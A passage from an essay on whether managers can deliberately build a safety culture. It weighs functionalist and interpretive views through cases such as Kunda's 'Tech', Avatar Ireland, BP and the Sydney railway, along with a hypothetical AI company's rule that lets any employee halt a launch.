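If an auditor finds the rule in the handbook and no halts in the log, she can't tell whether people settled their doubts early, thought the rule was for show or were afraid to use it. The chief executive can't easily correct a misreading either. Suppose that, in front of the whole company, he thanks the first employee who halts a launch. The testers take this as confirmation of what they already believed, the engineers see a well-executed performance, and the recruits notice that everyone now knows her name.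 Likewise, Cohen had a captain's permission to collect his debt, but that didn't control how the other French officers interpreted the sheep.

The case makes the argument persuasive, but the premise that leaders' acts work only through interpretation is too strong. If the company's software blocks every release that lacks a tester's signature, an unsigned launch can't go ahead, no matter what anyone thinks of the software. This exception is narrow, though, because the testers still decide whether to assess a release before signing or just sign as a formality.

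A larger gap in the argument is that leaders who don't control the meanings might still be able to determine the result. A chief executive who knew exactly how each group would read the rule could word it, time it and back it up to get the response he wanted. The argument must therefore also assume that leaders can't know the shared meanings well enough to do this.

There are good reasons to believe it. Different groups may read the same rule differently, as they do in this case. Van Maanen and Barley hold that members also constantly alter the meanings, usually in small ways. According to Morey and Luthans, anthropologists agree that the parts of a culture are connected, so that a change in one changes others, and a leader may disturb things he never thought about. And the employees who suspect a trap are the least likely to tell him. But all these obstacles are greater in some organizations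 than in others. The founder of a twelve-person company who eats lunch with everybody may know quite well how they will take a new rule, while the head of a company of five thousand almost certainly doesn't.

### What the argument supports

In *Building a Safety Culture*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker writes that a person's view of culture determines whether she thinks a safety culture can be "built". Someone who thinks it can't may mean that nobody can change a culture, that nobody can change one predictably, or that a culture changes only with its members' participation. Authors often fail to distinguish these claims, and the interpretive argument supports some of them much better than others.

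In the interpretive view, members are always adjusting their shared meanings, so culture changes all the time, and a leader's decisions are among the things they adjust to. The view therefore doesn't support the claim that nobody can change a culture. The launch rule changed something in each group, even if it only made the recruits more frightened.

The argument is meant to show that nobody can change a culture predictably, and it succeeds to the extent that leaders don't know what their staff share. Some results are also easier to predict than others. The chief executive can be fairly sure that sacking the first person who halts a launch will discourage the rest, but much less sure that thanking her will encourage them, because a frightened employee can explain away the thanks more easily than the sacking. If this is right, leaders can destroy trust more reliably than they can create it,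 which is a problem for anyone who wants to install a safety culture.

In a weak sense, the claim about participation is true but of little use to a leader, because members take part in any change to their culture by interpreting it. The stronger claim, that leaders have to consult members and win their agreement, doesn't follow. Employees come to fear redundancy without anyone consulting them about it. *Organizational Culture in a Wider Field* (Linstead, 2011), which also faults the mainstream literature for neglecting power, distinguishes the culture that managers devise and promote to their staff from the one that develops through the work itself. Employees' responses to the managers' version range from enthusiasm through grudging compliance to subversion, and grudging compliance can change what people do without their agreement. Consultation is still useful because leaders can learn from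 it. The chief executive could have asked the recruits, through someone they trusted, what they would make of the launch rule, and learned about the woman who lost her place.

Glendon and Stanton go further and infer, from managers' inadequate model of culture, that attempts to manipulate it are likely to fail. An inadequate model makes the result uncertain, but that doesn't make failure probable. People often succeed with a poor model of what they are doing, as bakers did for thousands of years before anyone understood yeast. We would have to look at managers' record to learn how often they fail. The inference is more convincing for rapid change, which is Glendon and Stanton's own example, because a manager in a hurry has less time to find out how people have interpreted her first move.

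### Leaders as members

Leaders are members too, and the founder of the boarding school that Pettigrew studied produced far more than an equal share of its culture. Alvesson thinks senior people are always managing culture in some way, because they frame what is important. Morey and Luthans contrast the simple societies of older anthropology, where people belong by birth and are roughly equal, with organizations, which are designed and hierarchical and which people join by choice. A chief executive has powers that no village elder has, such as hiring people who already share her outlook instead of trying to change people's minds.

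This objection shows that a picture of culture taken from villages understates what a leader can do, but not that she controls the shared meanings. In an account by Pasquale Gagliardi that Alvesson summarizes, members come to hold a successful leader's vision sacred. She may then find that vision hard to withdraw. As a member herself, she also interprets events through meanings she has stopped noticing, and may not understand how anyone could see her launch rule as a trap.

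### Change after decisions from above

Cultures do change after decisions from above, and Glendon and Stanton's own paper contains what looks like an example. They surveyed an industrial organization in 1994 and again in 1997, and employees' ratings improved on seven of the questionnaire's eight safety factors. The largest gains seem to have been in trust and confidence, which they attribute to planned organizational changes, although work pressure remained a problem. They had no comparison organization, so something else may have caused the improvement. They also hold that such questionnaires measure climate, meaning members' current perceptions of the organization, and reach only part of its culture.

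An interpretive scholar can accept the example and still argue that leaders often get a different culture from the one they decided on, or get the right one partly by luck. But if she says after every success that the members happened to take the change well, and after every failure that they took it badly, no result could count against her. Her argument is more useful as a prediction that leaders who make the same change in similar organizations will end up with noticeably different cultures. She would be wrong if leaders regularly got the culture they had specified.

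### Calling a culture unsafe

The interpretive view also seems to leave no standard for calling a culture unsafe. Van Maanen and Barley write that a group's culture is "not better or worse" than any other, merely different. They meant that a small group's culture is not inferior to a whole society's, which is a sensible rule for describing both. But an inspector who adopted it could not criticize the culture of a kitchen where the cooks regard burns as a mark of courage.

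She doesn't have to adopt it, because describing a culture and judging it are separate tasks. She can take her standard from the number of burned cooks, which doesn't depend on what they think of burns, and use the ethnographer's description to work out why the injuries continue. Interpretive researchers also make such judgements. Geertz said that misunderstanding had reduced the traditional pact in Cohen's story to "social farce", and Menzies thought the nurses' habits did little to relieve their anxiety and helped to drive students out of training.

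The standard still has to come from somewhere else, which is a limitation where accidents are rare or people disagree about what is dangerous. If the safety staff at an AI developer consider a model dangerous and the product staff consider it ready, an ethnographer can explain how each group came to its opinion, but somebody has to test the model to find out which group is right.

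## Whether the two views really conflict

Functionalists tend to conclude that managers can build a culture, while interpretive scholars tend to conclude that they can't. Both present their conclusions as following from what culture is. Hopkins thinks neither conclusion follows, because scholars have confused what a culture consists of with where it came from.

### Nature and origin

Hopkins calls the two camps managerialist and emergent. Managerialists treat culture as a device that management uses to control people, while emergent writers think it arises spontaneously from the group. His own definition, "the way we do things around here", covers a practice whatever its origin. Workers may have developed the practice among themselves, or management may have engineered it, and we can find out only by investigating that practice.

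Hopkins describes a building site where workers wear the required hard hats but not the required harnesses. He thinks we can be fairly sure that management engineered the wearing of hats, and that leaving off the harnesses emerged from the group. If so, a scholar who assumes that culture always comes from above, or always from below, will be wrong about one of the two practices. Hopkins would rather ask what limits leaders' ability to shape the culture of a particular work group.

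The distinction is sound, but the example is less clear than it looks. Hopkins infers where each practice came from by checking whether it matches the rule. The workers may have worn hats for years before anyone wrote the rule, to protect themselves from falling objects. Managers may also have unintentionally caused the missing harnesses by setting a schedule that leaves no time to clip and unclip a line.

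An interpretive scholar can reply that Hopkins has already taken a side in his definition. A manager who gets everyone to wear a harness has changed the culture if culture is what people do, but she may not have changed it if culture is what the harness means to them. Guldenmund (2010), in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, writes that from the interpretive point of view it is a "mortal sin" to infer a culture solely from descriptions of behaviour, and he cites the wink and the twitch. He also doubts that scientific inquiry can settle whether observing practices is enough, and thinks the answer depends mostly on which research paradigm, or set of basic assumptions, a scholar prefers.

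The reply is partly right. Hopkins counts something as a practice only if the group considers it the proper way to act, and he says such judgements come from shared assumptions, values or norms, so his definition includes some meaning, but not much. Suppose that workers on two sites frown at a colleague without a harness, on one site because he might fall and on the other because an inspector might close the site. By Hopkins's test, both sites have the same practice, but workers will probably behave differently on the two sites when the inspector is away. Even so, his main point holds. A scholar still has to find out where the meaning came from, however much of it she includes in the definition.

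### Four combinations

If what a culture is and where it comes from are separate questions, all four combinations of answers should be possible. The earlier sections include an example of each.

| | Designed | Emergent |
|---|---|---|
| Something the organization has | Punctuality on the Sydney railway, which managers produced with statistics, monitoring and penalties | Speeding on the same railway, a habit that affected safety although nobody had ordered it |
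| Something the organization is | The boarding school's shared rituals, vocabulary and stories, which its founder did much to create | The small culture of strangers in a stuck lift, who work out together what their situation means |

Guldenmund, describing researchers who treat culture as something an organization is, says that its present state is largely the result of its history, part of which may be "a realisation of its founder's convictions". A culture could therefore be shared meaning and also partly designed, a possibility the usual debate has little room for. The school's culture was not purely designed, because its masters and pupils had to accept what the founder offered. The speeding example also counts against the assumption that a variable must be under somebody's control.

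A culture can also fit the functionalist view at first and the interpretive view later. Thirty years after a founder's death, nobody may remember that he designed the weekly meeting, and members may have given it a purpose he never intended.

### Two thought experiments

Two imaginary cases illustrate the difference between a culture and the documents that managers write, but they are not evidence. Both take place at the AI company whose chief executive let any employee halt a launch. The testers saw that rule as protection, the engineers thought it was for show, and some recruits saw it as a trap.

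In the first case, the company replaces its entire staff at once with equally qualified strangers and keeps the same handbook. The newcomers read the launch rule, but none of them knows about the tester who was promoted or the woman who lost her place on a project, so the old interpretations are gone. They may take the rule literally, or expect it to work as a similar rule did at their last job, until somebody halts a launch and they see what happens to her. A few practices survive because the software still blocks any release without a tester's signature.

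In the second case, the staff stay and the company adopts a rival's handbook, under which only vice-presidents may halt a launch. The testers still raise their doubts early, and the engineers, who never used the old rule, hardly notice the change. The new rule may matter eventually, when a manager overrules a tester who can no longer halt the launch, but for some months working at the company would feel much the same.

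In both cases, culture depends more on the people than on the written rules. This fits the interpretive view, but a functionalist can accept it too. Schein's six primary levers include hiring and expelling people but not written rules. Replacing everyone is an extreme use of that lever. It would end the old culture, but management still couldn't specify how the newcomers would interpret the rule.

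Companies normally replace their staff one at a time, so newcomers learn from those who joined before them. After fifteen years, recruits may still fear the launch rule even though nobody at the company ever met the woman who lost her place. A manager can influence what newcomers learn, for instance by choosing who trains them, but she won't hear most of what they're told at lunch.

### Why both camps claim Schein

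Edgar Schein appears on both sides of this literature. Functionalists cite his levers and his remark that "leaders create and change cultures, while managers and administrators live within them". Hopkins, who quotes the remark, calls it deliberately provocative and thinks Schein meant to flatter top leaders into action.

Guldenmund bases an interpretive method on Schein's work. A researcher collects a group's espoused values and its artefacts, which are visible things such as buildings, dress and conduct. From these she forms a theory of the group's basic assumptions, predicts where they should appear, checks, and revises the theory until new material adds nothing. She can't simply ask the members, because they take the assumptions for granted. *Taming Prometheus* (2009), a review of the field by the sociologist Susan Silbey, also cites Schein among studies that treat culture as emergent.

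Both camps can claim Schein. He describes culture as assumptions so familiar that members no longer notice them, which fits the interpretive view, but he traces those assumptions to founders, leaders and solutions that worked, which fits the functionalist one. These positions are consistent, and they belong in the same part of the table as the boarding school. Still, Schein is not quite an interpretive scholar. Guldenmund observes that he never explicitly says whether another researcher would decipher the same assumptions, and seems to treat his own findings as definite and indisputable.

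### How much the members share

The has-or-is question also leaves out how much of a culture the members share. Joanne Martin, in *Organizational Culture* (2002), calls the dispute only the first on a long list of issues that divide culture researchers. Ten years earlier, Martin, in *Cultures in Organizations*, had sorted their work into three perspectives:

- Integration: members across the organization agree, their practices and symbols fit together, and little is ambiguous.
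- Differentiation: members agree only within subcultures, which may conflict, get along or ignore one another.
- Fragmentation: ambiguity is normal, and people agree on particular issues for a while without forming stable camps.

In a story Martin uses as an example, a 22-year-old IBM security guard named Lucille Berger refused to let the company's president, Watson, into a restricted area because his badge was the wrong colour. One of his companions hissed at her, asking whether she knew who he was, but Watson raised his hand for silence while another man fetched the right badge. A researcher looking for integration would take the story to mean that IBM's rules bind everyone. One looking for differentiation would notice that the executives expected an exception and that the guard was trembling. A fragmentation researcher might focus on the moment when nobody knew what Watson would do, and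 doubt that the next guard would be treated as well. Martin and her colleagues found versions of the story in many organizations, so it is weak evidence of what made IBM distinctive.

Martin regards the perspectives as frameworks that researchers impose, and denies that any of them could be the accurate description of a company. She reports three studies of one firm, "GEM Co.", which all looked for organization-wide agreement but reached different conclusions. In one, Martin and two colleagues compared GEM's annual report with those of other large corporations and found relatively little concern for employees. In another, Martin and one of those colleagues studied the firm's stories, rituals and jargon and found the theme that people were its most important asset. In the third, a researcher working independently looked for deeper assumptions and found, among others, "truth through confrontation"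 and "protect women". But each study drew on different material, and companies write annual reports for investors. The disagreement between the studies therefore shows only that the method affects the result, which is a weaker claim than Martin's.

Her claim is also hard to accept for some questions about safety. A patient researcher could find out whether both testers and engineers believe that raising a concern will damage their careers, and the answer might differ between two companies. Smerek, in *Cultural Perspectives of Academia*, notes that most studies contain all three perspectives and stress one, which suggests that agreement, division and ambiguity can exist together in varying amounts. These amounts matter to anyone who wants to install a culture, because a leader of a divided company has several cultures to change, and a leader of a company where people's agreements keep shifting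 may have trouble establishing anything that lasts. Guldenmund thinks the fragmentation view fits badly with something as stable as culture, but he also allows that an organization may have no culture of its own.

### Past, present and future

Guldenmund tries to reconcile three approaches, which he calls academic, analytical and pragmatic, by assigning them to the past, present and future respectively. The academic approach treats culture as something an organization is, and uses fieldwork to explain how the organization's past produced it. The analytical approach treats culture as something an organization has now, and uses questionnaires to score groups on several dimensions and compare them. People who use the pragmatic approach, often consultants, compare an organization with a desired state, change its structure and processes, and expect the culture to follow. He says this approach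 rests more on experience and expert judgement than on research into cultures.

In Guldenmund's account of the pragmatic approach, structure, culture and processes all affect one another, so changing the structure may not change the culture. He quotes a general manager who said his company needed many supervisors because "our people need to be watched constantly". A consultant could remove half the supervisors, but a manager who believes that would probably find another way to watch people.

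Guldenmund considers the three approaches complementary, but that doesn't help anyone decide which to believe when their results conflict. Le Coze (2019), in *How safety culture can make us think*, describes such a conflict on an offshore platform. The safety researcher Stian Antonsen found that favourable questionnaire results had preceded a near-catastrophe there, while an inquiry into the event gave a much worse picture.

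The approaches also differ on whether to judge a culture. An ethnographer tries to describe a culture without evaluating it, while a consultant starts with a standard to judge it against. Guldenmund calls the marriage of safety and culture unhappy for this reason, since safety has always implied a value judgment, while culture began as a value-free concept.

### Power and conflict

Silbey complains that most writing on safety culture leaves out who has power over whom. In a passage that Le Coze quotes, she says it contains hardly any reference to "power, group interests, conflict, or inequality". She thinks this omission often shifts responsibility onto the workers with the least authority.

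The 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, is one of her best cases. A spokesman for an American chemical industry association pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Eight months later, a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident, and federal inspectors found hundreds of longstanding violations there. Blaming national culture was convenient for the industry, but it couldn't explain both accidents.

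Silbey's discussion of BP's Texas City refinery supports her argument less fully. BP had listed worker fatigue as a root cause of the 2005 explosion. An independent panel traced the fatigue to managers, who met production targets through routine overtime instead of hiring more people. But the panel used the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times in about 150 pages and still held the corporate board responsible. People can evidently talk about culture without ignoring power, and Silbey says that such talk need not focus on low-level workers.

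Silbey also argues that in the twentieth century, regulation, insurance, unions and liability law spread the costs of accidents and gave powerful bodies a reason to prevent them. She thinks talk of safety culture flourished as governments dismantled that system and made individuals answer for risk. She counted more than 2,250 articles using the term from 2000 to 2007, compared with 570 in the previous decade. The count doesn't explain why the term spread, and she claims only an affinity between its spread and the dismantling. The term's origin in an international agency's report on a Soviet reactor doesn't fit her argument especially well.

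Antonsen makes a related criticism, that leaving out power makes organizations look more harmonious than they are. He wants researchers to study culture and power together. In the restaurant, if the cooks hide their burns because they think complaining is weak, the owner might try to change what a burn means to them. But if they hide their burns because he sacked the last cook who reported one, they may already value openness and fear losing their jobs. They need protection from him more than training. BP's safety managers had this kind of protection, because their careers didn't depend on the unit heads they had to oppose.

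Both views can obscure differences in power within an organization. Functionalists often treat top managers' aims as the organization's aims. When interpretive scholars say that all members produce the culture, readers can easily forget that some members can fire others.

Silbey herself proposes that competing centres of power can make technology safer, but she also reports Scott Sagan's finding that rivalries within the American military led people to hide information about near misses with nuclear weapons. Conflict probably helps when objectors have access to the facts and can speak safely, and does harm when each group protects itself by withholding what it knows.

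### Two waves and a market

Le Coze, who works at a French institute for industrial risk, places the has-or-is dispute in a first wave of debate about safety culture, from the late 1980s to the mid-2000s. He argues that a second wave has since added four positions without replacing the old ones.

Some critics, such as Silbey, attack the dominant idea of safety culture, and others, such as Hopkins, want to drop the term altogether. Hopkins objects partly to the wording. In "workplace culture" the first word identifies a group, but in "safety culture" it names a quality, so readers can't tell whether every organization has a safety culture or only the safe ones do.

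Other scholars study the idea with detachment. Le Coze puts Guldenmund in this group, along with Henriqson and colleagues. Their paper *The constitution and effects of safety culture as an object* (2014) uses the philosopher Michel Foucault's methods to examine how safety culture became an object of knowledge and what effects it has in companies.

A third group, including Antonsen, thinks the concept is useful if researchers connect it with power and subcultures. The group's forerunner was the sociologist Barry Turner. In 1989, he and two colleagues warned that managers cannot have a culture "bolted on" to an organization after a weekend course.

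The remaining authors promote tools, mainly maturity models, which rank organizations from bad safety cultures to good ones. Patrick Hudson, one of the best known, argued that academics' fine distinctions are "too fragile to base a system on". He has a point, since a refinery manager has to run a safety programme even while scholars disagree about definitions. But a distinction that is too fine to use in a training course may still explain why the course failed.

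Le Coze thinks a market helps explain both the enthusiasm and the hostility. Consultants, academics, publishers, regulators and companies exchange ideas about safety, and some become products. A maturity ladder sells well because managers can grasp it at a glance and apply it anywhere. It also gives them a sense of control and supports their claim to care about safety. Ethnography takes longer and is harder to package. The critics are reacting partly to this imbalance, though some of them also take part in the market. Hopkins has advised multinational companies, and a firm sells training videos based on his work.

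Le Coze admits he has no figures for the size of the market, and he calls for studies of what companies do with the advice they buy. His account explains why the installable version of safety culture would spread whether or not it worked. Because there is a commercial motive for promoting the idea, its popularity is poor evidence for it, though the motive doesn't make the idea false.

### Which inferences hold

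Culture could be what an organization is and still be open to deliberate change. A choir is a group of people singing together, and a conductor can change how it sounds by replacing the tenors. Interpretive scholars themselves hold that members keep adjusting their shared meanings in response to events, including what leaders do. Guldenmund repeats an estimate that substantial change in an organization's culture takes around twenty-five years, but adds that anecdotal evidence suggests this may be an overestimate.

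The claim that culture is something an organization has also doesn't imply that leaders can install it. A restaurant has a reputation, which critics can rate and which affects its takings. The owner influences that reputation every night, but he can't simply decide to have a better one, because it depends on what other people think of his food. Functionalists still need evidence that leaders' efforts to change culture have predictable results.

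The two camps still disagree about what to do when a safety programme fails. A functionalist will look for something management forgot to change or didn't change enough, such as bonuses that still reward speed. An interpretive scholar will ask what the staff thought the programme was for. Both may be right about the same failure, since engineers who see that their bonuses still reward speed have good reason to think the programme is only for show.

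## What happened when managers set out to change a culture

A culture programme can change what an organization says about itself, what its members do, or what they take their work to mean, and one of these can change without the others. If the functionalists are right, practices should change when leaders apply their levers consistently. If the interpretive scholars are right, members should turn the programme into something its designers didn't specify. Both predictions seem to have come true at an American technology firm that management writers admired in the 1980s.

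### The engineers at "Tech"

Kunda's *Engineering Culture* (2006), an ethnography first published in 1992, describes the engineering division of this firm, which he calls Tech. It draws on everyday conversations, company rituals, long interviews and management's own writing about the culture. Tech had grown from a couple of hundred people to tens of thousands at many sites. According to *Engineered Culture and Normative Control*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the book, management wanted the newcomers to absorb what it saw as its formula for success: hard work, sacrifice and belief in the company. Leaders delivered carefully staged messages, trained specialists taught the culture, and internal publications spread it. Tech was therefore trying to pass on a small company's culture to people who hadn't worked there when it was small, which is a different task from replacing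 a culture that has gone wrong.

Officially, the company was informal and flexible, and it rewarded initiative. Kunda argues that management was practising normative control, directing people's work by shaping what they think and feel. For example, a restaurant owner who wants his cooks to stay late can order them to or pay them for the extra hours. He can also persuade them that a real cook never leaves before the last plate goes out. If he succeeds, they will supervise themselves and feel guilty about leaving early.

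The engineers noticed what management was doing. A review of Kunda's *Engineering Culture* in the *Sloan Management Review* calls their usual response irony, because they accepted the culture while keeping their distance from it. The sociologist W. Richard Scott, summarizing Kunda, says the pressure affected employees even though they often knew they were being manipulated. An engineer might repeat a company slogan in a meeting with a slight smile, and still work until nine that evening. His colleagues would understand the smile, as the boys in Geertz's example understand a wink, but a visitor would miss it and record that he is loyal.

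Tech's management thus changed what people said and seems to have influenced how they worked, as a functionalist would expect. But the engineers also developed an understanding of the programme that management had not ordered. A summary of the study, also called *Engineering Culture*, describes two groups of scholars who had written about the company. One repeated management's claims that the culture drove employees to peaks of performance and personal fulfilment. The other thought these claims disguised a tyrannical attempt to get inside employees' heads. Neither account fits the engineers who treated the programme with irony, since they were neither fulfilled in the way the company promised nor fully controlled in the way its critics feared.

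The ethnography is strong evidence of how the engineers experienced the programme, but weaker evidence of how much of their effort it caused. Tech also ran highly competitive projects, and ambitious engineers might have worked late without the programme. We also can't tell how long the effect would have lasted if management had stopped repeating its message.

The economist Michael Piore, also commenting on Kunda, lists some people who fared badly at Tech. Some workers never got the autonomy that the company advertised, some committed themselves too deeply, and others overstepped the limits of that autonomy, often by accident. This last group matters for safety because an employee who has seen a colleague get into trouble for showing the wrong kind of initiative will probably hesitate to question a decision, even in a company that tells her to speak up.

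### Willmott's critique

Willmott (1993), in *Strength Is Ignorance; Slavery Is Freedom*, attacked the doctrine behind such programmes, "corporate culturism", which holds that managers should choose a company's core values and get employees to adopt them as their own. The title adapts the Party's slogans in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He returned to the argument in *Renewing Strength* (2003), where he recalls how far the doctrine had spread by the 1980s. The new vice-chancellor of the university where he worked sent every head of department a copy of *In Search of Excellence*, though Willmott supposes that most of them threw it away.

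Older schools of management thought had also hoped for willing workers. Willmott says that Elton Mayo and Douglas McGregor, two of their leading figures, assumed that employers and employees had shared underlying interests, so cooperation would appear once managers understood what people needed. Peters and Waterman thought managers had to build the consensus first. Employees could then have more freedom, because they would use it in ways the company liked.

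Willmott thinks this promise contradicts itself. Employees get "practical autonomy", but only within values that management has chosen. Peters and Waterman say that people in such companies either accept the norms or leave. Willmott compares this to Orwell's "doublethink", the ability to hold two contradictory beliefs and forget the contradiction when it's inconvenient. For him, autonomy includes weighing different values and deciding which to live by, and a company with a strong culture tries to remove the alternatives.

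This was mainly an ethical objection, but it also raises a practical problem for safety. A strong culture discourages ideas that challenge its core values, while a company that handles danger needs people who will tell their superiors that they are wrong. If safety is the core value, an employee who objects on safety grounds is conforming, but only when everybody agrees which choice is safe. When they disagree, she may find herself opposing management's idea of safety, and the stronger the culture, the more disloyal she will look.

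Willmott also expected the programmes to fall short of their own aims. The programmes rely on employees' other values being weak and easy to reshape, but people bring loyalties to work and form new ones there. Some will resist the programme as manipulation, and others will comply cynically, doing what the company rewards while keeping their opinions to themselves. He concedes that a practical manager may be content with this. Cynical compliance is enough if she wants workers to wear harnesses, since a harness works whatever the wearer believes. It is much less useful if she needs to hear about hazards that only the workers have noticed.

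Willmott supported these claims with very little data. Fleming (2013), in *Down with Big Brother!*, notes that Willmott says so at the start of the 1993 article, and that critics accuse the article of overrating managers' power and leaving out resistance. Fleming thinks the accusation is partly fair but finds resistance implied throughout, since managers wouldn't need to suppress dissent if there were none. He also thinks the article helped to change what scholars counted as resistance. In the early 1990s, many counted only open, organized action, such as a strike. But if a company wants its employees' beliefs as well as their labour, then mocking the company is a small refusal. By that standard, Kunda's ironic engineers were resisting, though it isn't clear that their resistance harmed the company.

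### Letting employees choose the values

Kenneth Cloke and Joan Goldsmith, two American writers whose 2002 book Willmott discusses, agreed with him that managers can't impose values from above. They proposed that employees debate values openly until they reach a consensus. They also wrote that employees who resent being managed keep information from their managers and let them make mistakes. In a dangerous industry, this may be the most harmful form of resistance, because managers will notice only that they are hearing less from staff.

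Willmott doubts that the remedy can work in an ordinary company. Cloke and Goldsmith also say that organizations should discourage and eliminate behaviour that undermines their values. Willmott points out that a particular person, usually a manager, has to do this, because an organization can't. Employees know this when they join the debate, so most will hide values that management wouldn't like or look for another job, and he expects the resulting consensus to be "patchy and flimsy at best". He makes an exception for labour markets where other jobs are so plentiful that employers are in a weak position to dispute what employees want, or so scarce that employees are in a weak position to dispute anything. A kind of agreement can then emerge, but it may disappear when the labour market changes.

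He may be too pessimistic about discussion. Employees can disagree with their employer about pay and still agree that nobody should be killed at work, so a debate about safety could be more honest than one about "flexibility". But his argument gives managers a way to judge such a debate. If employees never say anything management would rather not hear, management has probably learned only what they think is safe to say.

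*Cultural Control and the 'Culture Manager'* describes a consultancy that tried to win its employees' loyalty through organized "play" at company socials, and also gave them some freedom over their working lives. Peters and Waterman recommended a similar combination of fellowship and autonomy. The two might conflict if an employee who disliked parties did not feel free to skip them.

### An angry workforce that performed well

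In *Doing the right thing?*, Cushen and Thompson (2012) reported on a culture programme after such programmes had gone somewhat out of fashion. They studied "Avatar Ireland", their name for the Irish subsidiary of a very large technology company. The subsidiary had about 850 permanent staff, most of them graduates doing skilled technical work. Over six months in 2007, the research covered 25 meetings and 75 interviews, 39 of them with ordinary employees.

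About a year earlier, Avatar had launched a programme called "Brand Essence". The parent company's marketing department had interviewed customers about the brand, and its personnel department decided that employees should have the qualities customers admired. The culture was supposed to be passionate, reliable and innovative, and employees were supposed to show qualities such as empathy and optimism. The chief executive and directors introduced the programme, and all staff attended training and received DVDs on how to behave "on brand". This was an unusually pure attempt to install a culture, since the company took its description of the culture from people who didn't work there.

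The programme came with an "Employment Deal" that promised rewards and career development to employees who did their part. But Avatar set basic salaries at the market median and paid high performers only slightly more, and employees' jobs often grew without a promotion or a pay rise. Although the company was making large profits, its parent had promised investors higher returns and kept cutting costs. Jobs disappeared through voluntary redundancy, outsourcing and centralization. Management presented the redundancies as a way to meet challenges and "maximise our opportunities", and one director praised the process as "really people-centric".

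Cushen and Thompson found that skilled employees at Avatar could be uncommitted, angry and high performing at once. The company was puzzled, because its personnel practices ranked in the top 5 per cent of an Irish competition for good places to work. It had transformed its official statements within a year without winning the commitment they described.

Both views can explain this. In Schein's functionalist account, leaders teach a culture through what they reward and where they put resources, and at Avatar the pay and the job cuts contradicted the DVDs. Cushen and Thompson similarly conclude that the company's financial targets and the way it organized work did much to shape how employees felt about the company. An interpretive scholar would say that employees understood the talk of optimism in light of the job cuts. These explanations are nearly the same, so Avatar is a poor test of which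 view is right. It is better evidence that a company cannot install a culture by describing it well and training everyone in it.

Cushen and Thompson also separate performance from commitment, which advocates of strong cultures had tied together. They cite research showing that people may feel attached to their team, profession or union but not to their employer. They also quote Kunda and Ailon-Souday, who argued in 2005 that disloyal companies teach their employees to be loyal to their own skills and careers. An engineer with professional pride might therefore report a fault in a product while despising the company that sells it. That is encouraging for safety, but the company can't take credit for her pride, and if she leaves, her replacement may have less of it.

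A study of one company over six months can't show how common this is. It also can't show that Brand Essence caused any of the anger, because the redundancies alone might have caused it all.

### Results that nobody intended

Harris and Ogbonna (2002), in *The unintended consequences of culture interventions*, argue that unintended consequences often limit or prevent the changes managers want. They observe that few researchers had examined what culture programmes led to, even though culture is supposed to be central to management. Critics had been predicting unintended consequences for years, mostly without collecting evidence.

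An unintended consequence is different from a plain failure. If the restaurant owner holds a meeting about burns and nothing changes, he has wasted an hour. But if the cooks decide from the meeting that he is building a case against somebody, they will hide burns they used to mention, and he is worse off than before. The interpretive view predicts that this will happen sometimes, because the cooks decide what the meeting was about, but it doesn't predict how often. We can't easily learn this from case studies either, since researchers may well prefer to write about programmes that went wrong in interesting ways.

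Two further studies examine the people between top management and the rest of the staff. For *The False Promise of Organizational Culture Change*, Ogbonna and Wilkinson (2003) interviewed managers at one of Britain's leading grocery chains and studied its documents, because researchers had paid little attention to how culture programmes affect managers. Middle managers are subject to these programmes and also have to pass them on. A store manager who privately doubts the new values can still recite them to his staff, but they have worked with him for years and will probably notice his doubt. In *Subcultural tensions in managing organisational culture*, Ogbonna and Harris (2015) studied tensions between subcultures at an English Premier League football organization. A single message from top management has to make sense to every subculture, such as both the cooks and the waiters in a restaurant.

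Wankhade and Brinkman (2014), in *The negative consequences of culture change management*, documented a gap between the stated aims of a culture programme in a British ambulance service and its unintended consequences. They conclude that evaluators should look for harm as well as check whether a programme met its objectives. A company that pays for a programme to increase reporting, for instance, will count reports but may not notice that supervisors now spend less time on the floor because they are processing those reports.

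### The railway and BP

The railway around Sydney met its planned objective of punctuality, but speeding was an unintended consequence. An evaluator who followed Wankhade and Brinkman's advice a year before the 1999 accident would have checked the trains' speeds as well as their arrival times.

Hopkins uses the railway to show that structure creates culture, and the link he describes is convincing. But he doesn't describe the railway before managers began monitoring punctuality so closely, so we can't see whether the culture changed. The drivers might already have been proud of their punctuality, and the monitoring might only have reinforced it. The case shows how an organization can maintain a practice at every level more clearly than how it could acquire one. His argument also doesn't depend on what the drivers believed, since a driver who loved punctuality and one who feared a penalty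 would both have been tempted to speed.

After the 2010 blowout, BP gave its safety managers a separate reporting line, which is closer to what a company would do if it wanted to change. Hopkins says the resulting culture emphasized "operational excellence" more than before. His short account quotes only one witness, who is one of the safety managers, and gives no accident figures, examples of a unit head backing down, or indication of how long the change lasted. The reform clearly changed the structure, and it probably changed some management meetings, since people who can object safely are more likely to object. Hopkins doesn't show whether it changed conduct on the rigs.

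The timing makes the case even harder to interpret. The blowout had nearly destroyed BP, so everyone there had a powerful reason to take safety seriously, regardless of who reported to whom. A company that copied the reporting line without a recent disaster might get less from it. The best argument for BP's approach is that fear fades, but a manager whose job is to raise safety objections will still have that job ten years later. To test this argument, we would need to know what happened at BP after the fear had faded.

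Both structures fit Hopkins's view that leaders take their priorities largely from outside pressure, such as the public outrage at BP. He often hears safety managers say they are lucky to have a chief executive who is personally passionate about safety, and he asks why so many have one now when their predecessors two generations ago apparently did not. He thinks it much more likely that the world has become less forgiving of accidents than that chief executives have become morally better people.

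If he is right, companies give their leaders' culture programmes some credit that belongs to whoever frightened the leaders. Leaders still matter because they choose how to respond, and BP's could have answered the same outrage with just a slogan and a set of DVDs.

Both cases fit the functionalist view better than Tech or Avatar does. Managers used specific structures to change or maintain specific practices, without needing to win anyone over first. Hopkins expects values to follow practices in time, but he gives no evidence that this happened in either organization. An interpretive scholar could therefore accept everything he reports and still want to know what BP's engineers thought the safety managers were for. Engineers would bring problems early to safety managers they saw as allies, but would tidy up before each visit if they saw them as head office's spies.

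### Giving a programme the credit

Kunda, Cushen and Thompson, and Hopkins describe organizations without comparing them with similar ones that had no such programme or structure. To credit a programme with an effect, we would want to know how people behaved before it began and what happened over the same period in a comparable organization. Glendon and Stanton's surveys of 1994 and 1997 included a starting point but no comparison organization, and most of the other cases had neither.

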